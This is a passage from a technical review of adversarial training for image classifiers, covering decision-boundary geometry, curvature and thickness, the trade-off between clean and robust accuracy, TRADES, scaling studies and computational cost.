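An attacker looks for the nearest point on the boundary, but random noise in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest path there. Along such a direction, a flat boundary is typically about 55 times as far away as its nearest point, or is never reached. The distance to the boundary in a random direction therefore depends on distant parts of the boundary, which need not move as the nearest part does.

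He and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary by stepping outward from each image until the prediction changed. They used 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10, and for MNIST a full set of 784, each followed forward and backward. PGD training moved the boundary farther away in random directions on CIFAR-10 but brought it closer on MNIST. So on MNIST, PGD training made the network more robust to worst-case changes but less robust to random ones.

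Paiton et al. found a flaw in this procedure. He et al. cut off colour values at the limits of the allowed range, which bends the directions towards one another. When Paiton et al. repeated this on 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still at right angles, so the directions don't cover the space evenly. But the flaw affects both networks, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any claim about the whole space.

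Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) chose the directions by their visual content in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. A standard transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). They restricted DeepFool to one band of frequencies at a time and measured the ℓ2 distance to the boundary within that band. After standard training on MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

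Two experiments suggest that these differences in distance to the boundary come from the data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the pattern of distances largely swapped too on MNIST and ImageNet. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its boundary was far from the images in those frequencies, yet it lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 27% on images without high frequencies. The researchers conclude that a network builds boundaries only along features that helped it tell the training classes apart.

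Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary in every frequency band, and the increase was largest in the high frequencies on all three datasets. This is surprising because the changes made to CIFAR-10 images during training were almost entirely in the low frequencies.

The group bases its answer on artificial data with two features, either of which is enough to separate the classes. One is a small shift that a flat boundary can separate, and the other is a large alternating pattern that needs a zigzag boundary. When the shift was below 0.2, the network used the zigzag and almost ignored the shift. When the shift exceeded 0.5, the network used the flat boundary instead. Moving the training points slightly in one direction therefore changed the boundary in another. Adversarial training may work similarly, by making some features unreliable so that the network stops using them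 and loses the boundaries that depended on them. On CIFAR-10, the network seems to have stopped using fine texture.

The effect can also be local. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network continued training after 100 of its training images were replaced with adversarial versions. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the direction of the adversarial change, but much less around 1,000 unmodified images.

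The explanation fits the measurements, although nobody can list the features of real photographs the way they can for artificial data. The distances also ignore the limits on colour values, so some of the largest may be distances to points that aren't possible images.

### Which classes lie across the boundary

Adversarial training also changes which classes an image borders on. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class that each of the 50 directions led to, and computed the entropy of these classes. Entropy is zero if all directions lead to the same class and highest if they lead to each of the nine other classes equally often.

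| Class of the image | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
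| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for every class except bird and ship, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. In the larger network, entropy rose for only six of the ten classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. The entropy for cats rose a lot in one network and fell in the other. Each figure comes from ten images, so the overall tendency towards more varied neighbours is more believable than the result for any one class.

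Paiton and colleagues interpret the greater variety as a weaker link between closeness to the boundary and similarity of meaning. A cat image, for instance, may border on many classes besides the animals it resembles. But the changes to the image seem to become more meaningful. For example, to make the adversarially trained network mistake a ship for a car, the search added shapes that look like wheels.

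He and colleagues recorded which neighbouring classes they reached from an image in random directions. They call the share of directions that end in the most common neighbouring class or classes "purity". Adversarial examples just across the boundary had very high purity, because most directions led back to the original class. The classes around unaltered images were more mixed. This difference was large enough for a small second network to detect adversarial examples using only purities and distances to the boundary. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the detector wrongly flagged 3.6% of unaltered images and missed 1.2% of adversarial examples from the attack it was trained on. He and colleagues point out that a new attack might imitate the surroundings of an unaltered image.

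### Curvature of the boundary

At a point on the boundary, the gradient of the score difference F_ij is perpendicular to the surface. If we move a little way along a curved boundary, this perpendicular turns. The shape operator is a matrix that gives the rate and direction of the turn for every direction of movement along the surface. Its eigenvalues, the principal curvatures, describe the bending along a set of directions at right angles to one another. For a unit step v along the boundary, the curvature is

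−vᵀHv / ‖∇F_ij‖₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F_ij. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one fewer than the number of inputs. On a sphere of radius r they all equal 1/r, and on a flat surface they are all zero. With the sign used here, a positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image on either side of the point, and a negative one that it bends away.

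The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside each linear region and undefined at the borders between regions. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained new networks with ELU units, which are smooth and hardly changed the accuracies. They measured curvature in ten directions for each of 50 images.

The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary than the standard network, both near test images and at points between pairs of test images. The flattening was greater near the images. It was also clearer within the directions the search had found than within random ones, where even the standard network's boundary bends little. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, but near images the standard network's average curvature tended to be negative. A smaller check on the WideResNets, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar results.

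Part of this flattening may occur simply because the boundary is farther from the image. At the boundary point nearest to an image, no positive curvature can exceed 1 divided by the distance, because otherwise the boundary would curve towards the image and come closer to it at another point. Moving the boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.8 lowers this limit from 10 to 1.25. Negative curvatures have no such limit, so distance can't explain why the boundary also bends away from the image less.

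### Curvature of the loss

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) mainly measures the curvature of the loss, although many discussions of flat boundaries cite it. The researchers took an 18-layer ResNet with standard training and trained it further on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then computed the eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix at 100 test images by comparing gradients a short but finite distance apart. The eigenvalues fell sharply after the extra training. The paper shows the boundary itself only in two-dimensional slices, where it also looks flatter.

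The loss can be curved even where the decision boundary is flat. For example, a two-class linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) has a flat boundary. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the score for the correct class, and its second derivative along w is ‖w‖₂²/4 = 6.25 at the boundary. Doubling the weights and the offset raises this to 25 without moving the boundary. A drop in the loss's curvature is therefore not enough to show that the boundary has become flatter, because less steep scores alone can cause it.

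In the CIFAR-10 network, the average alignment between the loss gradient and the direction in which the loss curved most rose from 0.43 before adversarial training to 0.90 after it, where 1 means perfectly aligned. Near the boundary, the gradient points across it, so most of the strongest curvature that remains after adversarial training probably isn't bending of the boundary.

The curvature of the loss still matters for robustness, because it affects how soon a change can push the loss past the point of error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated the loss around an image as quadratic and proved that the shortest harmful change r* satisfies

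‖r*‖₂ ≥ (‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

where g is the gradient of the loss, ν its largest curvature and c the increase in loss needed for an error. If g lines up with the direction of largest curvature, the two sides are equal. With ‖g‖₂ = c = 1, the distance is close to 1 when the curvature is close to zero, 0.5 when it is 4, and 0.33 when it is 12. The same flattening lets a simple attack do almost as well as a long one.

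To test whether the flatter loss causes robustness or is only a side effect, the group trained networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss and no adversarial examples. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the 18-layer network reached a robust accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training. A larger network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Reducing curvature therefore gives much of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all.

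### Errors in earlier curvature formulas

Several earlier papers give formulas for the curvature of the boundary, usually without a derivation. Paiton and colleagues tested two of these formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. The one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis had an average error of about 150,000 on a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every curvature should be 0.1. The formula is meant to remove the part of the second-derivative matrix that points across the boundary, but it doesn't divide the gradient by its length.

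The other formula, by Poole and colleagues (2016), includes that division. Its average error on the same sphere was 0.01, and Paiton and colleagues count it as wrong too. But in all nine of their tests, the error equals what one extra zero would add to an otherwise correct list of curvatures. The formula returns one value per input dimension, although the boundary has one dimension fewer. An extra zero hardly matters among 3,072 values, so this error is no reason to distrust the formula's results.

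Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the values in the earlier papers may be correct for the cases those papers studied, since the code used can differ from the printed formula. Their method was accurate to within rounding error on all nine spheres. For the claim that adversarial training flattens the boundary itself, their measurements on 50 images are therefore better evidence than the larger body of work on the loss.

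### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that depends on the network's confidence as well as on the boundary. They take a training image x_r that the network assigns to class i and an adversarial version x_s that it assigns to class j. Let g_ij be the probability of class i minus that of class j. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line between x_r and x_s on which g_ij lies between two chosen values, α and β:

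thickness = average of ‖x_r − x_s‖₂ · (share of the line where α < g_ij < β)

They mostly use α = 0, which is the boundary itself, and β = 0.75, so the thickness is the distance over which the network goes from undecided to fairly confident.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary's thickness is 1.95/‖w‖₂, provided the line is long enough to cover it. With w = (3, 4), the thickness is 0.39. Multiplying the weights and the offset by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner without changing any predicted class or any point's distance to the boundary. A network's boundary can therefore be thin or thick whether it is close to the data or far from it.

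Yang and colleagues adversarially trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the penalty on large weights. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test images. The average distance to the boundary didn't distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. Neither did the smallest distance, because every network had a few images almost on the boundary.

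Two networks with the same average distance can differ in how many images lie farther from the boundary than the attack budget, and therefore in robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues also had to approximate the distances along the direction of an attack. Their result is a reason not to rely on average distance, but it doesn't show that thickness can replace the full set of distances.

The evidence that adversarial training itself thickens the boundary is limited. In the direct comparison, the boundary was thicker after adversarial training than after standard training, but the images were saturated, meaning their colour values had been pushed towards the extremes. Ordinary photographs might give a different result.

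### Flat near the data, but perhaps with more pieces

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) conclude in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that robust networks have more complex boundaries, which seems to conflict with the evidence for a flatter boundary. They use "complexity" to mean the number of flat pieces that make up the boundary. They infer an increase from the positions of the training images, without counting the pieces.

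One measurement compares each CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 nearest training images from another class. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat surface can normally separate one image from that many others. The measurement then uses the weighted blend of those neighbours that lies closest to the image. If this blend is within the perturbation budget, a robust classifier should give it the same class as the image. But a flat surface with all the neighbours on one side also has all their blends on that side, so the boundary has to bend to put this blend on the image's side.

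An ℓ2 perturbation budget may be problematic even if it is less than half the distance between the closest two training images of different classes. In CIFAR-10 that distance is 2.75, and Kienitz and colleagues found 132 blends that were less than half of that (1.38) from an image, the nearest at 0.58. They tested 13 published robust networks on these blends, along with copies of the networks that they had retrained in the standard way. In the four pairs whose results appear in the main text, the robust networks assigned the image's class to 79% to 94% of the blends, and the retrained copies did so for 50% to 62%.

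This is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. The standard networks also gave at least half of the blends the original image's class, so by the same reasoning their boundaries bend in many of these places too. A robust network may also misclassify some of the neighbours in a blend, and then it can give the blend the image's class without any bend in the boundary. The results at 132 points also provide no evidence about bends elsewhere. Kienitz and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a more complex boundary in one place makes the whole boundary more complex. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found no such blends and could draw no conclusion.

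The argument also depends on the budget. Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is below 0.58, so the argument doesn't imply that its boundary has extra pieces. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, so it can require extra pieces.

Even if the boundaries of robust networks do have more pieces overall, they can still be flatter near the data. A regular polygon with 100 sides has 25 times as many sides as a square, but it turns by only 3.6 degrees at each corner instead of 90. The bends can also lie far from the images, where the perimeter penalty is small.

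Paiton and colleagues' search found both flat regions and multiple pieces or bends in the boundary of a single adversarially trained network. The second direction, at right angles to the shortest path from the image to the boundary, reached the boundary within a length of 2 for 94 of the 100 images. A single flat boundary would run parallel to that direction and never meet it, so around most images the boundary either bends or consists of several surfaces, often with different classes behind them. The standard network's boundary also has this structure, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training adds pieces.

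Theory gives some support to the idea that adversarial training makes the boundary more complex. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) compares how complex a network must be for three tasks, given certain assumptions about the data. Classifying unaltered inputs requires complexity that grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions, D. Being robust on the N training examples as well adds a term of roughly N times D. Being robust on new inputs requires complexity that grows exponentially with D. The paper argues that adversarial training tends to produce the second kind of network, which is accurate on new inputs but robust mainly on its training examples. This would mean a modest increase in complexity, but the result describes the whole network and doesn't count the pieces of the boundary.

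Other work suggests that more robust classifiers have simpler boundaries, at least close to the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of linear regions near the training points dropped suddenly late in training, while adversarial robustness improved. In Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial example, shifting the training points slightly replaced a zigzag boundary with a flat one. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) takes adversarial examples as a sign that standard training produces overly complicated boundaries, and cites a common belief that an accurate and robust boundary should be fairly simple.

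Measurements on a few networks and images suggest that adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter near the data. The boundary could be flatter there and still have more pieces in total, but the evidence for such an increase is indirect. Testing it would require counting the pieces in networks of the same design after standard and adversarial training.

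## What adversarial training costs in accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than standard ones. RobustBench is the main public record of networks' accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. It tests each network with AutoAttack and lists a lower figure if someone finds a stronger attack. In spring 2026, the top network in its CIFAR-10 ranking was still one from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table compares that network with the site's strongest ImageNet network and some simpler ones.

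| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (a large transformer) | Adversarial | 78.6% | 59.7% |

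The two ResNet-50s in the table share a design, and the robust one has 12.5 points lower clean accuracy than the standard one. The best robust networks score only one point lower than the best standard networks on CIFAR-10 and two points higher on ImageNet, but they are much larger, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with standard ones. The next table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

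| Data and budget | Robust networks | Loss against the best standard network | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, was in a network trained so that its robustness can be proved.

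The fairest comparison is between robust and standard networks of the same design, but for about half of the networks, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact design and used a related design instead. Many of the robust networks also trained on millions of synthetic images that the standard ones did not, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trains the same three transformers on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, so differences in design don't affect the comparison. Standard training gave clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%, a loss of roughly eight to nine points.

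Clean accuracy falls further as the budget grows. With a single-step method from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% at a budget of 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255 and 79.8% at 8/255. *RobustART* (2021) reports that training at a very small budget, 0.5/255, raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks, such as ResNets.

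Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in ways that tests on clean images don't show. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, RobustBench lists an accuracy of 74.4% for the standard network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unusually bad case, and adversarial training improves accuracy on average across the many kinds of corruption in that test set.

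### How far scale can reduce the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low simply because the networks and datasets are too small. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss with a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Two of these constants, B and E, depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

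The fit suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the old record. Reaching the 73.7% in the table took more computation and 300 million synthetic images.

Because of the constant E, the formula predicts that robust accuracy could reach at most about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images.

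To find out why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, they got about 64% right. If they had also correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or had produced a recognisable object of another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%.

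Three people from one team can't give a precise estimate of human accuracy. But the invalid images, about 7% of the test set, are evidence against the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. A network that kept the original label on all of them would disagree with people.

No later network had beaten the 73.7% robust accuracy on RobustBench by spring 2026, but a newer one has higher clean accuracy. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a transformer with 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, to make synthetic images and to guide the classifier. The guidance comes from an extra loss term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the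 original. Adding this term raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%.

RobustBench's ImageNet list leaves out a much stronger result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. trained a very large transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images, and beat the previous record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.4 points.

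### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

TRADES is the most common way to control the balance between the two accuracies, and both Bartoldson's and Huang's groups used it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that the network gets wrong under attack:

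robust error = clean error + boundary error

This is the same split as in the perimeter formula: the boundary error is the share of inputs that the network gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 give the following errors:

| Network | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
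| TRADES | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| The 2024 record holder | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

With the same network design, TRADES had 2.2 points more clean error than PGD training but 11.3 points less boundary error. The boundary errors are lower bounds because they were measured with attacks.

The training loss has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

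The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the original and the altered image. The attack therefore searches for the change that moves the prediction most, whatever the correct label is. The constant β sets how heavily the loss penalizes this movement.

Suppose in a two-class problem that network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. Its two loss terms are 0.105 and 0.226. Network B gives 0.8 and 0.7, for terms of 0.223 and 0.026. With β = 6, the total loss is 1.46 for A and 0.38 for B, so training favours B, whose prediction is less confident on the original image but changes less under attack. With β = 0.5, the totals are 0.22 and 0.24, so training favours A.

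In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, raising β, the weight on the robustness term in the training loss, from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%. Splitting a network's errors into those on clean inputs and those that appear only under attack doesn't imply that one kind must rise when the other falls, because a network could in principle have neither.

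### An argument that the loss is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed data for which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

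With η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of 10,000 of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on the weak features can therefore exceed the 95% accuracy available from the strong feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η. This makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so the attacker can't flip its sign with the same budget.

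Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy, so it misclassifies only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, so when it contradicts the weak features, the classifier has to follow the weak ones at least four times out of five.

In the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, the attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class. These inputs then look exactly like unaltered inputs of that class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times out of five, which now gives the wrong answer. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, which is 19% of all inputs. A classifier that reaches this limit gets none of the other 5% right under attack, so 19% is also the maximum accuracy over all inputs.

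In general, if the clean error is at most δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Adversarial training should produce this classifier, lowering clean accuracy by about five points. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds for every possible classifier.

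This applies to photographs only if they contain useful features that an attack can reverse within the budget without changing what the image shows.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be accurate on both clean and adversarial images. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest ℓ∞ distance they found between images of different classes was 0.21, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031.

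If every possible image of one class is more than 2ε from every possible image of another, a classifier can be perfectly accurate even when images are changed by up to ε. It can assign each point to the class of the nearest possible image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues therefore attributed the loss of accuracy to training methods, which they found either failed to make networks smooth enough or generalised poorly to new images.

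However, distances between the images in a dataset can't prove that the classes as a whole are separated. Random samples from Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on those data.

The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found lie within 8/255 of a test photograph, but people no longer see the photograph's class in them. So the distance between two photographs is a poor guide to how much one can alter a photograph before its class changes.

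Even when a perfect classifier exists, training may not produce it. For example, assigning each image to the class of its nearest training image is perfectly accurate on the training set but works badly on new photographs.

### Explanations based on too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the ideal classifier is both accurate and robust, but robustness takes far more examples to learn. The data fall into two classes, scattered around opposite centres. One labelled example can be enough for high accuracy on clean inputs, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

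For example, suppose inputs have a million features, each averaging 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 10. We can use a single positive example as the weights of a linear classifier. When we multiply the weights by a new input and sum the products, the noise in the weights mostly cancels. A positive input scores about 1,000,000, give or take 100,000, so the classifier is almost always right.

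An ℓ∞ attack lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. Because ‖w‖₁ sums absolute values, the noise in the weights doesn't cancel, and it raises the average size of a weight from 1 to about 8. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 4 million, which is more than enough to reverse the prediction. If we average 100 positive examples instead, the noise in each weight falls to 1 and the attack lowers the score by only about 0.58 million, so the classifier is robust.

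This explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding altered examples with correct labels can make a model worse on ordinary inputs, even if the family of models being trained includes a perfect one.

We can see this in a linear model with three inputs. The true output is x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and we choose the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, as simple training methods tend to do. This gives the weights (0, 0, 1), which ignore x₁. If we add an altered version of the example, (1, 1, 0), whose true output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1).

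The new model handles the alteration correctly, but it has also learned to use x₂, which has no effect on the true output. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, with average squares of 1 and 10, the average squared error is 1 for the first model and (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75 for the second. With enough training data, both models would learn the true rule and the loss of accuracy would disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that, in linear regression, extra unlabelled inputs can prevent this loss if the standard model supplies their labels.

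Results on CIFAR-10 fit these explanations fairly well. In the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, a WideResNet trained without synthetic images had 84.6% clean and 55.3% robust accuracy. A WideResNet of similar size had 91.1% and 63.4% with a million synthetic images, and 92.4% and 67.3% with 20 million. The two accuracies rose together, which shouldn't happen if the features that help clean accuracy always reduced robustness. However, the runs with more images also trained for longer, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

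Most of the early loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to have been avoidable. This evidence doesn't rule out an unavoidable loss in the last few percentage points, where invalid images matter, or on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues' best clean accuracy was 70.0%.

### Weaker perturbations for images near the boundary

Another way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to change which images adversarial training attacks at full strength. Researchers have disagreed about how to treat training images that the network classifies correctly but that lie very near the decision boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL give these images more weight. Other methods, including MMA training, HAT and TE, reduce their weight or their perturbations.

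Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these images matter. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using PGD to perturb correctly classified images by up to 8/255 and leaving misclassified images unaltered. They called a correctly classified training image a boundary sample if an attack limited to 0.8/255 could make the network misclassify it. In separate runs, they cut the perturbations to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary samples or for all the other correctly classified images.

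Using weaker perturbations on boundary samples had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Using weaker perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

A plausible reason is that full-strength training rarely moves such images more than 8/255 from the boundary, so they count as failures under attack whichever budget the training uses. Ding and colleagues' theory supports this explanation, because a training budget far above an image's boundary distance can bring the boundary even closer. Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, a mismatch between changes to the input and changes inside the network. They think this mismatch makes the boundary needlessly complicated, but the evidence on boundary complexity is mixed.

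The full method, RAAT, combines the smaller budget with a second loss term. To compute this term, RAAT makes two varied copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The term encourages the network's prediction for the blend to match the same blend of its predictions for the copies before the attack. The table gives results for the 18-layer ResNet, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method with a related consistency term but without the smaller budget.

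| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

RAAT improved on PGD training in every column, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. Its advantage over Cons-AT was at most 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Much of the gain may therefore come from the consistency term, and little from the smaller budget. On a larger WideResNet, RAAT's clean accuracy was practically the same as PGD training's on both datasets.

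The first experiment is more informative about the disagreement over weighting than the finished method is. It suggests that giving boundary samples more weight is unlikely to make a network more robust, while using weaker attacks on them can preserve some clean accuracy. However, the experiment used only one network, one dataset and one main threshold. Comparisons of published methods don't resolve the disagreement. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT reached only 17.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and MMA training, which takes the opposite approach, reached only 18.4%.

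### Which classes lose most

Some classes can lose much more accuracy than the average loss of a few points. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, examined an 18-layer ResNet after PGD training on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 93% for cars and 65% for cats, and its robust accuracy was 67% for cars and 17% for cats. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the gap. They found no comparable gap in clean accuracy after standard training.

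Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to some classes being more varied and therefore harder to learn. It appears even with one input variable and two equally common classes. If class A has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and class B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the boundary with the lowest clean error is at −0.17. It misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B.

An attack with a budget of 0.5 moves every input towards the other class. The boundary with the lowest error under this attack is at 0.12. On unaltered inputs, this boundary misclassifies 1.3% of class A and 18.9% of class B. The average error on unaltered inputs rises from 8.5% to 10.1% because errors on B increase, even though errors on A fall. Anyone who needs a particular class to be reliable should therefore check its accuracy separately.

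### The cost in computation

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Single-step methods avoid most of this extra computation but risk catastrophic overfitting.

The large synthetic datasets also increase the computation needed for training. The network with 73.7% robust accuracy took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. By the usual rule of thumb, the 2023 language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²². Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would need about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the data-centre chips available in 2024. They conclude that further progress depends on better training methods and network designs.

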